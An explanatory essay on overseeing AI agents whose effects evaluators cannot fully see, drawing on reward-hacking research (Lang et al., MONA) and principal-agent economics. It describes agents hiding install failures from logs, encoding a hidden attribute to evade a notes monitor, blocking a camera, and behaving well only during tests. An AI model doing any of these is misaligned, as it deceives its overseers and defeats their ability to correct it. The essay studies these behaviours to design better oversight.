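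### An alarm that stays quiet

Suppose the overseer can't see attacks directly, so it gives the agent 10 points for every month in which an intrusion detector raises no alarm. The detector catches nine out of ten intrusions, and without protection, attackers get in during 30% of months. If the agent repairs the system's weak points, intrusions fall to 5% of months, the alarm sounds in 4.5% of months, and the agent earns an average of 9.55 points a month.

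The agent could instead alter the detector so that it catches only one intrusion in a hundred. Attackers still get in during 30% of months, but the alarm sounds in only 0.3% of months, and the agent earns 9.97 points. To earn as much honestly, the agent would have to reduce intrusions to about 0.33% of months, one-fifteenth of the rate its repairs achieved. The agent gains more by tampering when the system is harder to protect.

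An overseer who records everything the agent sends may still not recognize tampering, because a message's effect depends on the machine that receives it. The same 400 bytes might do nothing to one version of a logging program but trigger a bug in another that stops it from recording connections from a certain address. To recognize the tampering, the overseer would need to know which version is running, that the bug exists, and why the address matters.

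### What an evaluator can miss

Sometimes no evidence of an effect reaches the evaluator. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT looking something up online. Users don't see the pages it reads, but they can still give its answer a thumbs up or down, and OpenAI's privacy policy allowed the company to train models on that feedback. If the answer omits a warning that appeared on one of the pages, a user who sees only the answer has no reason to mark it down.

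The overseer observes other effects but doesn't understand them. Suppose an agent changes one line of a firewall's settings to restore a customer's connection. The overseer reads the new line and confirms that the connection works, but doesn't realise that the change also exposes an old payroll server to the internet.

An effect can also arrive after the evaluator has given the reward. Suppose an agent installs a security certificate that lets browsers trust a website, but doesn't arrange for anyone to renew it. The site works when the overseer tests it. A year later the certificate expires and browsers block visitors. The overseer would understand this failure immediately, but by then the training algorithm has already used the score.

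These gaps need different remedies. A fuller record would help the ChatGPT user but not the overseer of the firewall, who already has the relevant line. Waiting would reveal the expired certificate, but only after a year, and waiting reveals only what the evaluator can observe and understand.

### Scoring by foresight and scoring by results

An overseer can score an action in foresight, by predicting and judging its consequences, or in hindsight, by letting the agent act and judging what happens.

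In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano described an AI that proposes a particle accelerator design and defends it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see whether it has good consequences, or refuse it and lose whatever the AI had learned. Christiano also pointed out this loss to Dai.

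An overseer who scores actions by foresight can mark down a good action whose merits it can't see or approve a bad one whose harm it doesn't expect. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the first error with move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo in its second game against the grandmaster Lee Sedol. Such an overseer would have discouraged the move, which top players at first took for a blunder and people recognized as brilliant only after the game.

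Results were a reliable guide in that case because the rules of Go determine who has won. When a score can be wrong, a high-scoring strategy that people can't understand may be a discovery, or it may have reached an unfamiliar situation where the score no longer measures what the developers care about. Farquhar and colleagues argue that developers can't assume people will notice such a failure or be able to tell it from a discovery.

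Scoring by results also gives the agent a reason to influence the evidence. The quiet alarm is an example, since the overseer judged the agent by what the detector reported. A stronger agent will find more ways to do this because it better understands how its actions affect the evidence.

The results of long-term plans, such as those for the city transit systems, arrive too slowly to be the only basis for the reward, so Christiano argued that the reward would have to include the overseer's own predictions. The overseer can combine observation and prediction by letting the agent act, watching the short-term consequences, and using them to predict the rest. But in many situations the agent can take only one of the actions the overseer is comparing, so the overseer has to compare what happened after that action with its guess about what would have happened after the other.

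### Training on a partial view

Lang and colleagues worked out what happens when developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback and the human sees only part of what the agent does. In their model, the agent passes through a sequence of states $\vec{s}$, such as the successive states of a computer, and the sequence has a true total value $G(\vec{s})$, called its return. The evaluator sees only a record $\vec{o}$. From the record, the evaluator forms a belief $B(\vec{s} \mid \vec{o})$, which is a probability for each sequence that might have produced it, and values the record at

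$$V(\vec{o}) = \sum_{\vec{s}} B(\vec{s} \mid \vec{o})\, G(\vec{s}).$$

The evaluator then compares pairs of records, and prefers $\vec{o}$ to $\vec{o}'$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(V(\vec{o}) - V(\vec{o}'))}}.$$

The number $\beta$ sets how reliably the evaluator picks the record that looks better. The standard training algorithm assumes that the evaluator's choices reflect what happened, but they reflect how things looked. Lang and colleagues show that if the same events always produce the same record, the algorithm gives each sequence of events the value $V$ of its record, up to a constant. The agent therefore learns to produce records that look good.

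In their main example, an agent installs software for a user who sees only a log file. One of the packages is CUDA, which lets programs run calculations on a graphics card. The agent can add a short instruction that discards error messages. If the installation then fails, the log looks the same as if the agent had never tried to install CUDA.

Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6, a failure that appears in the log is worth −2, and a concealed failure is worth −10 because the user goes on to rely on broken software. Not trying is worth 0. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance that it didn't try, so the evaluator values that log at −1.

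| What the agent does | Average true value | Average value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 2 | 2 |
| Installs and discards errors | −2 | 2.5 |
| Doesn't install | 0 | −1 |

Training on this feedback produces an agent that discards errors. If $\beta$ is 1 and the evaluator compares a silent log with one that shows an error, the evaluator prefers the silent log 73% of the time. An evaluator who knew that the silent log hid a failure would prefer it about once in 3,000 comparisons.

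A more suspicious evaluator would prevent this. If the evaluator puts a 20% probability on hiding, a silent log is worth −2, the same as an error message, so the agent gains nothing by discarding errors. Lang and colleagues derived the equivalent threshold for their own version of the example, and in simulated training the agent's behaviour switched exactly at that threshold, as predicted.

The trained agent always tries to install CUDA and always discards the errors, so the right level of suspicion would be 100%. As with the fast programs, one in forty of which had a hole, the evaluator's estimate stops being accurate once the agent adapts to it. Lang and colleagues note that an ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the agent behaves would give the right scores on average, even without observing anything, but they consider this unrealistic.

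They also give a mathematical example in which the agent conceals bad luck it had no control over. An agent can therefore learn to hide failures that aren't its fault.

### When the evaluator is too suspicious

Distrust also has drawbacks. In another example, the agent installs NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. By default, the log shows only errors, so it doesn't show a successful installation. The agent can choose a verbose setting that confirms success, but this produces a long printout that the user would rather not see.

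Suppose again that the installation succeeds half the time. A quiet success is worth 6, a success with the printout is worth 5, a failure is worth −2, and not trying is worth 0. The agent should install quietly, which is worth 2 on average, compared with 1.5 for the verbose installation. But if the evaluator believes that a silent log means success only 10% of the time, it scores a silent log at 0.6. The quiet installation then earns −0.7 on average, because failures still score −2, while doing nothing earns 0.6. The verbose installation still earns 1.5, so the agent learns to produce printouts that nobody wants.

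A more trusting evaluator makes things worse. If the evaluator believes that silence means success 90% of the time, it scores a silent log 5.4, and the agent can get that score every time by doing nothing. No level of trust makes the quiet installation score highest, because doing nothing always leaves a silent log, while a quiet installation sometimes leaves an error message. Lang and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with their own values, where agents given standard training chose the verbose setting when trust was 10% and skipped the installation when trust was 90%.

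They call the behaviour in the CUDA example deceptive inflation, which means that a policy looks better because it increases the evaluator's average overestimate. They call the unwanted printouts overjustification, which means that a policy reduces the evaluator's average underestimate but actually performs worse. For example, a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting describing last week's work leaves the adviser better informed but with no time to discuss what to do next.

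Lang and colleagues prove that if the record depends only on what happened, and the policy that looks best is not really best, then that policy must show at least one of these faults. The comparison is with a policy that is truly best but doesn't look best. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true return of a policy $\pi$ and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ the average return it appears to have. Let $\bar{E}^+(\pi)$ and $\bar{E}^-(\pi)$ be the evaluator's average overestimate and underestimate. By definition,

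$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + \bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi).$$

The policy that looks best has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ than the truly best policy but a lower $J$. Its difference $\bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$ must therefore be larger, which requires a larger overestimate $\bar{E}^+$, a smaller underestimate $\bar{E}^-$, or both. A larger overestimate counts as deceptive inflation because the policy also looks better, and a smaller underestimate counts as overjustification because the policy is actually worse.

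These definitions don't depend on what the agent intends. They measure only what the evaluator comes to believe and what the policy is worth.

The theory assumes that the evaluator calculates expected values, which real people don't do. Lang and colleagues call this assumption optimistic and expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice. Their paper mentions an early case in which evaluators misinterpreted the movement of a simulated robot hand. It also cites *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2024) among the more detailed evidence that training on feedback from evaluators with partial information or limited time can make models deceptive.

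The model also leaves out errors caused by false statements from the agent, because its record depends only on what happened. In practice, an AI that manages someone's savings could let them shrink while assuring the owner that they are growing.

### Accounting for what the evaluator can see

If developers know what the evaluator believes after seeing each record, they can build those beliefs into the training algorithm. The algorithm would then treat a preference for a silent log as a preference for a 10% chance of a concealed failure and a 90% chance that the agent didn't try.

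Even then, the feedback may not determine what the evaluator values. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent discarded errors. Suppose the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely and values success at 6 in both. The evaluator would make the same choices if success were worth 26 when the agent discards errors and −14 when it doesn't, because the average is still 6. A learner that settled on 26 and −14 would train the agent to discard errors, and further feedback would never correct it.

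Lang and colleagues call this remaining freedom the ambiguity. It is the set of changes to the returns that some reward function could produce and that average to zero under the evaluator's belief for every record. If zero is the only such change, as in the NumPy example, the comparisons determine the returns up to a constant, and small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small mistakes about the returns.

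Standard training found the best policy in none of the four simulated settings, two for each example, while the adjusted algorithm found it in three. In the fourth, a CUDA setting, ambiguity remained and the agent still discarded errors. The theory predicted ambiguity in the other CUDA setting too, so the paper attributes the success there to luck. The results therefore support the adjusted algorithm only where the feedback leaves no ambiguity.

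The simulated evaluator's beliefs were also known exactly. With real people, developers would have to specify or learn what each rater assumes, and nobody forms a belief about the complete state of a complicated system. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling raters' expectations about the features that matter to them, such as whether a package works. They also suggest combining a few expensive evaluations, in which the rater sees everything, with many cheap ones, or letting the rater question the agent about what happened. Questioning the agent would require a way to elicit honest answers.

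### Training on one step at a time

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind leave the evaluator's view as it is and instead change which rewards the agent learns to pursue. Their method is called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA).

It addresses multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the designers would not want if they understood it. In the single-step kind, one bad action is enough to earn the reward, while the multi-step kind needs at least two actions, none of which is enough alone. A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment that it can react to. For example, an agent could hack its reward over many steps by weakening the detector in January and then earning points until December for each month in which the detector reports nothing.

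In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action $a_i$ in state $s_i$ that maximises

$$r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right],$$

which is the immediate reward plus the expected later rewards up to the final step $T$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Weakening the detector pays because it raises the later rewards.

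Removing the sum would remove that incentive, but it would also remove any incentive for useful groundwork. MONA therefore adds the overseer's own estimate of how much the action improves future prospects, and the agent maximises

$$r^{I}(s_i, a_i) + r^{A}(s_i, a_i),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is this forward-looking approval. David Lindner, a co-author, told AXRP (2025), a podcast, that the feedback still rewards good long-term plans but doesn't reward plans that people don't understand.

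For example, suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It earns 1 point for correct tests and 1 point if the program passes them. The program passes thorough tests 60% of the time and trivially easy tests every time. The overseer also gives thorough tests 0.3 points of approval. Even with this approval, an ordinary agent prefers easy tests, because they earn 2 points in total and thorough ones earn 1.9 on average. Under MONA, the agent chooses its tests on the first step's reward alone, so it prefers thorough tests, which earn 1.3 points at that step, while easy ones earn 1.

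Farquhar and colleagues explain the difference in terms of control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over a quantity if it could do better by setting that quantity directly. They prove that an ordinary agent has such an incentive over every present and future state and reward, while a MONA agent has one only over the present state, the immediate reward and the approval. A MONA agent can still gain by misleading the person who gives the approval, but not by arranging for that person to be misled later.

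The proof requires that approval not depend on the action's observed consequences. If the overseer waited until December to grade what the agent did in January, the quiet alarms would affect the grade and the incentive to weaken the detector would return. MONA therefore excludes scoring by results, even for the short-term consequences that Christiano would let the overseer watch. The overseer can still be slow and expensive, and during training developers could base approval on prediction markets or whole research projects.

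Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three environments:

- In the coding environment, a language model based on Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests and then a program, much as in the example above. Ordinary training led it to write tests that all had the same correct output, so that a program could pass them trivially.
- In the loan environment, a model of the same kind rewrote an application and then decided whether to accept it. The applicant's nationality affected how the loan performed, and a monitor checked the model's notes for any mention of it. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode the nationality in a form the monitor missed and then used it in the decision.
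- In the camera environment, a much simpler agent moved blocks around a grid while a camera checked its work. It was supposed to score with one block, but ordinary training led it to block the camera and score twice.

MONA prevented the hack in each environment. In the coding environment, across ten training runs of each method, MONA agents scored lower on the training reward but did much better on separate, high-quality tests. MONA also worked fairly well with noisy approval. When approval depended on outcomes, multi-step reward hacking could occur again.

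The camera environment resembles the security example, because in both the agent interferes with the instrument that measures its success. But Farquhar and colleagues built all three environments to contain a hack, and the two with language models last only two steps. The experiments show that the mechanism works, but they give little evidence of how much MONA would reduce an agent's ability on long, realistic tasks.

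Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to reduce performance somewhat, because an agent that never learns harmful strategies its overseer can't understand will not learn excellent ones the overseer can't understand either. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose potential for harm they considered limited. MONA also doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since dispositions acquired elsewhere in training may lead a model to pursue a reward hack.

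MONA doesn't help when a single bad action already earns a high score. Farquhar and colleagues give sycophancy as an example, because a flattering answer pleases the user at once. Similarly, the agent that changes the firewall restores the customer's connection with one edit and receives its full reward immediately, and MONA would not help the overseer notice the exposed payroll server.

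## Hidden information in principal-agent economics

Employers, insurers and shareholders also have to reward work they can't fully see. Economists have studied this problem since the late 1960s. They call the party who delegates the work the principal and the party who does it the agent, and ask how the principal should pay the agent.

Economists distinguish hidden action from hidden information. Hidden action means that the principal doesn't see what the agent does, as when an employer can't tell whether a night guard made his rounds. Hidden information means that the agent knows something relevant that the principal doesn't. For example, a customer can watch a mechanic replace the brakes and still not know that the old ones were fine.

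Plagiarism involves hidden information, because the overseer can read the whole story but doesn't know its source. Secretly weakening an intrusion detector is a hidden action. Hidden information can also conceal an action that the overseer can see, as with the 400 bytes that stop a logging program from recording connections.

### Paying for a result

Suppose a company hires a contractor to install a server. Careful work raises the chance of a year without faults from 0.6 to 0.8 and costs the contractor $c$ in extra labour. The company can see whether the server fails but not whether the contractor was careful, so it offers a bonus $b$ for a year without faults. Care pays for the contractor if

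$$0.8b - c \ge 0.6b, \quad \text{that is, if } b \ge 5c.$$

With a bonus of $5c$, the company pays $4c$ on average for care that costs $c$. The contractor keeps the other $3c$. Economists call this an agency rent, the extra an agent earns because the principal can't see everything. The company could recover it by cutting the contractor's fixed fee by $3c$. If the contractor won't accept that, the company should pay for care only if a year without faults is worth more than $20c$ to it. If it could see the care and pay for it directly, the threshold would be $5c$.

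Now suppose that careless work causes faults only after the contract has ended. The chance of a year without faults is then the same whether or not the contractor takes care, so the contractor expects the same bonus either way, and no bonus is large enough to make care worthwhile.

For an AI agent, $c$ is the score it gives up. In the earlier example, a program that skipped a security check ran slightly faster and scored a point higher, so $c$ was one point. If some test came back clean 80% of the time with the check and 60% without it, a five-point bonus for a clean result would make up for the lost point on average. Developers can award as many points as they like, so the size of the bonus is no obstacle. The reward fails when nothing the overseer observes depends on whether the agent included the check.

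### The informativeness principle

Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, worked out when an additional piece of evidence allows a better contract. Let $a$ be the agent's action, $x$ the result and $y$ the additional evidence. He proved that $y$ is worthless exactly when the probability of seeing $x$ and $y$ together can be written as

$$f(x, y; a) = g(x, y)\, h(x; a).$$

The action appears only alongside $x$, so once the principal knows the result $x$, $y$ gives no further information about what the agent did. In every other case, $y$ is valuable, however noisy it is. Economists call this the informativeness principle, which *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) describes as what researchers believe to be the field's most robust result.

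In a simple insurance example from his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) considers a householder whose precautions make a break-in less likely but don't affect how much a burglar takes. The insurer should charge the same deductible for any break-in, because the size of the loss gives no further information about the precautions.

The server contract shows that weak evidence, such as the fault record, is worth keeping even when much better evidence is available. Suppose the company can also read a maintenance log, which is complete 90% of the time after careful work and 30% of the time after careless work, independently of any faults. If the company pays a bonus whenever the log is complete, the bonus needs to be only about $1.67c$, and the average cost is $1.5c$. If it pays only when the log is complete and the year passes without faults, the average cost falls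 to about $1.33c$.

Holmström assumed an agent who dislikes risk, for whom better evidence makes pay less uncertain. Harris and Raviv (1979) found that a principal gains nothing from monitoring an agent who is indifferent to risk, and an AI trained to maximise its average reward seems to be such an agent. This doesn't show that overseers needn't monitor AI agents, because the result depends on letting the agent bear the full outcome, as a tenant farmer does who pays a fixed rent and keeps the crop. An overseer can do this only if it can measure the outcome, and in informed oversight it can't. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, point out that when the principal can't observe the benefit well enough, the incentive problem remains even if the agent is indifferent to risk.

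An overseer should therefore look for evidence whose probability depends on what the agent did or knew. Adding ten raters who read the same code and lack the same fact will reduce the noise in the average score, but their scores won't be any lower when the code contains a hidden vulnerability. A record of the books an agent opened while writing a story is informative because it would look different if the agent had copied.

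Holmström also showed that a principal can save money by gathering the extra evidence only when the result is bad. This is sensible for an employer but can go wrong if the agent controls the result the principal sees. An overseer who follows this policy will rarely investigate an agent that has made its bad results harder to detect.

A larger difference between these contracts and AI oversight is that the principal in Holmström's model knows how likely each observation is under each action, so she can predict what the agent will do. Holmström finds it surprising that the best contract still pays the agent as if she were inferring his effort from the evidence, when she already knows that he is working hard. An AI's overseer has no such knowledge. Training may produce an action nobody has considered, and the overseer's estimate of what a clean test means will then be wrong.

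### When the principal can measure only part of the work

Most jobs have several parts, and some are easier to measure than others. Holmström and Milgrom discuss the proposal to pay teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. Holmström and Milgrom showed that a fixed wage can be the best contract here, even if the principal has a good, objective measure of one part of the work and the agent responds strongly to pay. In general, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be on every other task that competes with it for the agent's time.

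Suppose a programmer has ten hours to divide between making a program fast and making it secure, and the program's value is the hours spent on speed multiplied by the hours spent on security. Spending five hours on each gives a value of 25. If the employer pays only for speed, the programmer spends all ten hours on it and the value is zero. With a fixed wage, the programmer gains nothing by neglecting security and can do as the employer asks.

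Some of the measured work can also be worthless to the principal. Holmström gives a model in which the measure is $x = e_1 + e_2$ but the principal benefits only from $e_1$. Here $e_2$ is manipulation, and a stronger incentive on $x$ produces more of both. He cites Wells Fargo, which judged its branch managers on daily sales. Some of them opened accounts for customers without the customers' knowledge. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, and it later paid $185 million in penalties and lost much of its reputation.

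An AI agent scored on speed and on whether alarms stay silent is in a similar position, but developers can't solve the problem with a fixed wage. People will usually do some work without a bonus, but a model learns nothing if every action earns the same reward. Developers could come closer to a fixed wage by training less hard on the part they can measure and relying on whatever good habits the model already has, but the model would then be less capable at the measurable part.

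Holmström and Milgrom also found that employers should divide work so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. Developers could similarly use strong rewards to train one model to make programs fast and leave security to another, so that the reward for speed doesn't draw the second model away from security. But they would still need some way to train the second model.

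An overseer with a veto faces a milder version of the problem. In *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight*, Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson (2007) modeled an agency whose overseer sees only some of its effort and can do nothing except block new rules. Oversight could improve the rules, but the agency put too much effort into what the overseer could see and too little into the rest.

### When silence gives the agent away

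A principal may be able to learn what only its agent knows by being suspicious when the agent stays silent. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure About Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, independently in the same year, made this argument about sellers who know the quality of their goods. Under the usual rules, which Georgiadis sets out in *Module 13* of his lecture notes on information economics, the seller can prove that the quality is at least a certain level or say nothing, but can't make a plainly false claim.

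Suppose a scanner rates the security of a program from 1 to 5, with each rating equally likely. The agent sees the rating and can either show the overseer the scanner's report or say nothing. The overseer scores the program at the rating it expects.

1. If no agent showed its report, every program would score 3, the average. An agent with a 4 or a 5 does better by showing its report.
2. A silent agent must then have a 1, a 2 or a 3, so silence scores 2. An agent with a 3 now shows its report.
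3. Silence now scores 1.5, so an agent with a 2 shows its report as well.
4. Only agents with a 1 are left, and their silence tells the overseer so.

The overseer learns every rating without running the scanner. The argument requires that the agent can prove what it knows at no cost, and that the overseer knows the agent has the information.

The last condition usually fails in informed oversight. Suppose the agent runs the scanner only half the time and the overseer can't tell whether it did. A silent agent may be hiding a bad rating or have no rating to show. Agents with a rating of 1 or 2 withhold their reports, agents with a 3 or more show theirs, and the overseer gives silent agents a score of about 2.57. An agent that knows its program deserves a 1 therefore gains more than a point and a half by withholding the report.

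The overseer could fix this by requiring a scan every time, because it would then know that the agent has a rating. But it can require only information it knows to ask for. If training has taught the agent to recognise a weakness that no scanner looks for, the overseer has no reason to be suspicious when the agent doesn't mention it.

Proof can also be unavailable, because an agent that has found no security hole can't prove that there is none. One way to try to make up for these missing conditions is to reward the agent for informative explanations.

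### Small chances of detection and large penalties

Saunders's scheme of rare checks and large penalties follows a rule of the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who wrote in 1789 that a punishment should grow "in proportion as it falls short in point of certainty". Suppose an agent gains $g$ from a forbidden act, and the overseer catches the act with probability $q$ and subtracts a penalty $P$. The act leaves the agent worse off on average only if $P > g/q$. If the chance of detection is 1 in 1,000, the penalty must be more than 1,000 times the gain.

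Economists had already reached a similar conclusion. Holmström noted that if a check reveals exactly what the agent did, and the principal can impose high penalties, then an arbitrarily small chance of checking is enough to make the agent act as the principal wants. In practice, penalties for people are limited because an employer can't fine someone more than they own, but an AI agent's reward has no such limit.

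The scheme is attractive because a 1-in-1,000 chance of finding the evidence is easier to arrange than a 90% chance. Saunders suggests, for example, that the overseer could inspect a few randomly chosen locations in the agent's memory. He also proposes using the scheme to stop an AI from disabling its off switch. Developers would halt the AI at a random moment, examine its memory for plans to disconnect the switch or hide information, and penalise it if they found any. This would only work if the AI started out safe and transparent and the developers could detect any attempt to change that.

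The scheme's assumption that the agent correctly models the altered reward is hard to satisfy with reinforcement learning, because agents learn about penalties by receiving them. To estimate its average reward to within $\epsilon$, an agent needs roughly as many attempts as the variance of the reward divided by $\epsilon^2$. In the plagiarism example, where copying gains 2 points, a 1-in-1,000 chance of detection and a penalty of 2,000 give a variance of about 4,000, so the agent would need to copy around 4,000 times to estimate its average reward for copying to within one point. With a 1-in-a-million chance and a penalty of two million, it would need to copy about four million times.

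Developers could speed this up by showing the agent examples of copying with the penalties attached. But the agent might learn only that those particular ways of copying are bad, and developers can't write examples of the methods they most need to deter, which are the ones they haven't thought of. Alternatively, they could let the agent ask during training what penalty a given action would bring if the overseer received a given suggestion. An agent that understood the value of such questions could learn to avoid the penalty without incurring it. Nobody has shown how to train an agent to do this reliably.

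False accusations raise the penalty needed to deter dishonesty. If the overseer also penalises honest work with probability $f$, the penalty must exceed $g/(q - f)$, which has the same form as the contractor's bonus. For example, if the overseer catches one copy in 1,000 and wrongly accuses one original in 5,000, the penalty must exceed 1,250 times the gain, and an honest agent loses more than a quarter of that gain on average. No penalty deters dishonesty if the overseer accuses honest and dishonest agents equally often.

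### The dispute over agency rents

In 2019 Christiano described a future in which AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as profit or reported crime, increasingly at the expense of what people want, until people lose control of society's direction. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson objected that this is a story about agency that doesn't fit what economists know about the subject.

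Hanson argued that economists usually model agents as perfectly rational, and so as smart as any agent could be, and that these models typically predict "limited and modest" rents and losses. He expected the losses to grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work, so people who delegated more to better AI would still benefit overall. He suspected that a twelve-year-old monarch choosing someone to manage the kingdom would be better off with a more capable manager.

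Stuart Armstrong, in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, answered with examples of monarchs whose managers had turned on them. Richard III, the protector of the young Edward V of England, deposed him and probably had him killed. Athitayawong, who became king of Ayutthaya at the age of ten, lost his throne to his chief administrator after 36 days. Armstrong argued that economists find modest losses because they study places where courts and rivals punish agents who go too far, and that nobody should count on institutions being able to punish powerful AI systems. His examples show that agency can fail disastrously, but not that capable managers made such failures more likely. Showing this would require comparing how often child rulers and adult rulers lost their thrones, since adults were better able to judge their advisers.

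The models Hanson relied on also leave out much of what worries people about AI. Very few have a principal who reasons less well than the agent, because economists more often study sophisticated firms dealing with less sophisticated customers or workers. Nearly all assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take.

The server contract shows how much depends on that last assumption. With a bonus of $5c$, the contractor expects to gain $3c$, whether careful or not. Suppose the contractor can also fake a clean fault record, which costs $0.5c$ and works 95% of the time. Faking earns $4.25c$ on average, so the contractor fakes the record. A company that knew about the trick would not have offered the bonus, but one that didn't would pay more than it expected and get careless work. Economists have little reason to publish such a model, because the bad outcome follows immediately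 from the principal's ignorance, so the lack of such models in their journals is weak evidence that the outcome is unlikely. It doesn't show that the outcome is likely either, since that depends on what an AI could do and what its overseer would know.

Hanson claims that smarter agents are not more problematic "all else equal". He lists hidden information among the factors that make agency problems harder, so his claim doesn't cover a more capable AI that also knows more that its overseer doesn't. Hidden information matters even in Christiano's game, where the overseer is more capable than the AI.

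Christiano didn't think his scenario required unusually large rents. He expected AI systems to earn ordinary rents that would together make them rich and influential, and he thought people would probably still be better off in absolute terms unless they came into conflict with the AI systems. Agency models estimate how much an agent can extract while doing its job, but they don't predict what it will do with those rents.

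Phelps and Ranson (2023), whose abstract appears in a comment on Hanson's post, provide some direct evidence that language models can act against a principal's interests. Agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principal's objectives in a simple online shopping task. These models are now old, and the finding doesn't show how large the losses would be on important work.

### Delegating without punishment

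Economists have since begun to model AI agents that nobody can punish. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, consider a principal who can only test an AI and then decide whether to deploy it. The AI may share the principal's goals, or it may be misaligned and prefer an action the principal considers bad. A misaligned AI that can tell tests from real work behaves well in every test and badly once deployed, so the tests are useless.

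But developers can erase an AI's memory between tests and make the tests look like real work, which an employer can't do to a person. The AI then has to behave the same way every time, or choose at random with the same probabilities every time.

Suppose a misaligned AI gains 1 if it takes the bad action after deployment, loses 1 if it takes the good one, and gets 0 if the principal never deploys it. The principal deploys it only if it takes the good action in all $N$ tests. If it takes the good action with probability $\gamma$, it expects to gain

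$$\gamma^N(1 - 2\gamma),$$

which is highest at $\gamma = \frac{N}{2(N+1)}$. With one test, it behaves well a quarter of the time and passes a quarter of the time. With four tests, it behaves well 40% of the time and passes all four only about 2.6% of the time. Being too good would spoil its gains after deployment, and being too bad would prevent deployment altogether.

Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen prove that with enough tests, the principal can screen out misaligned AIs almost perfectly, even if the AI has some hints about whether the task is real. When a misaligned AI's payoff from deployment is high enough, the principal may instead prefer to deploy it and rely on the tests to keep it behaving well much of the time.

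Their result answers part of Armstrong's objection, because it doesn't rely on courts or fines. But it assumes that the principal can recognise a bad action once the AI has taken it, even if she couldn't have identified it beforehand. An overseer who can't tell a disguised copy from an original story after reading it would pass the copy in every test. The agent could then copy every time, with or without its memory, and still be deployed.

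## Asking the agent to explain itself

An overseer who can't recognise a disguised copy would recognise it at once if the agent named the original. When Christiano described informed oversight in 2016, he considered four ways to find out what the agent knows and found a flaw in each. The four were to use only models that people can understand, train a second model to explain the first, reward one model for both its action and its explanation, or train the action and the explanation on separate scores.

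### Readable models and separate explainers

A bank could decide on loans with a list of 20 rules, and an overseer who read the list would know everything the model used. But nobody has found a readable list of rules that can write a good essay or spot an attack in raw network traffic, so developers train neural networks for these tasks. Reading a network's weights doesn't help, because a person would need almost 32 years to read a billion of them at one per second and would still understand almost nothing. Limiting the agent to what the overseer can read closes the knowledge gap by making the agent know less.

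A second model could do the reading instead. The developers reward this explainer for giving the overseer information that helps it judge the agent's actions. The explainer's reward doesn't drop when the overseer gives an action a low score, so it has no incentive to cover for the agent.

An explainer is hard to build because it has to know what the agent knew. If it sees only the essay, it has to search through a million books, just as the overseer would. If it can also inspect the agent's internal workings, it has to find out what they mean, which may be harder than writing the essay. The explainer may therefore need to be more capable than the agent. But developers who had a much stronger model would want to use it for the work itself, and would then need something to explain that model.

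Asking the agent to explain itself also requires a way to measure how informative an explanation is. If the measure is how much the overseer's opinion changes, a false but persuasive accusation scores as high as a true one. The overseer can check an accusation of plagiarism by opening the book it names, but many claims about an action can't be checked this way.

### One reward for the action and the explanation

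The agent itself already knows what it knows, so Christiano considered having it produce both an action $y$ and an explanation $z$, and rewarding it with

$$B(x, y, z) + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{Info}(x, y, z).$$

Here $B$ is the score the overseer gives the action after reading the explanation, and $\mathrm{Info}$ is how much the overseer learned from it. Each unit of information is worth $\lambda$ points.

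Suppose the agent in the earlier plagiarism example writes essays instead of stories. An original essay scores 6, a disguised copy scores 8, and a copy the overseer recognizes scores 0. If the agent names the book it copied, the overseer gains about 20 bits of information. If it combines passages from five books and names them all, the overseer gains about 100 bits. An original essay has no hidden source to reveal, so the agent gets no reward for information.

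| What the agent submits | Reward at λ = 0.05 | Reward at λ = 0.1 | Reward at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original essay | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Copy of one book, source hidden | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Copy of one book, source named | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Copy of five books, all named | 5 | 10 | 50 |

If $\lambda$ is below 0.08, the agent copies one book and doesn't disclose it. If $\lambda$ is above 0.08, it copies five books and names them, and it would copy ten if it could. The agent is honest in the second case, but it chooses its essays for the number of confessions they contain, just as the agent in the earlier example chose the supplier with a scandal to report.

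A copied essay with a hidden source scores higher than an original essay at every value of $\lambda$. Rewarding the agent for harmless details, such as why the essay opens as it does, wouldn't change this, since the agent could supply the same details about a copy.

### Separate scores for the action and the explanation

Developers could avoid the trade-off by training the two outputs on different scores, $B$ for the action and $\mathrm{Info}$ for the explanation. The part that writes the explanation then gains 20 bits by naming the source and loses nothing when the essay scores 0. The part that writes the essay learns that copies score 0 because the explanation reveals them.

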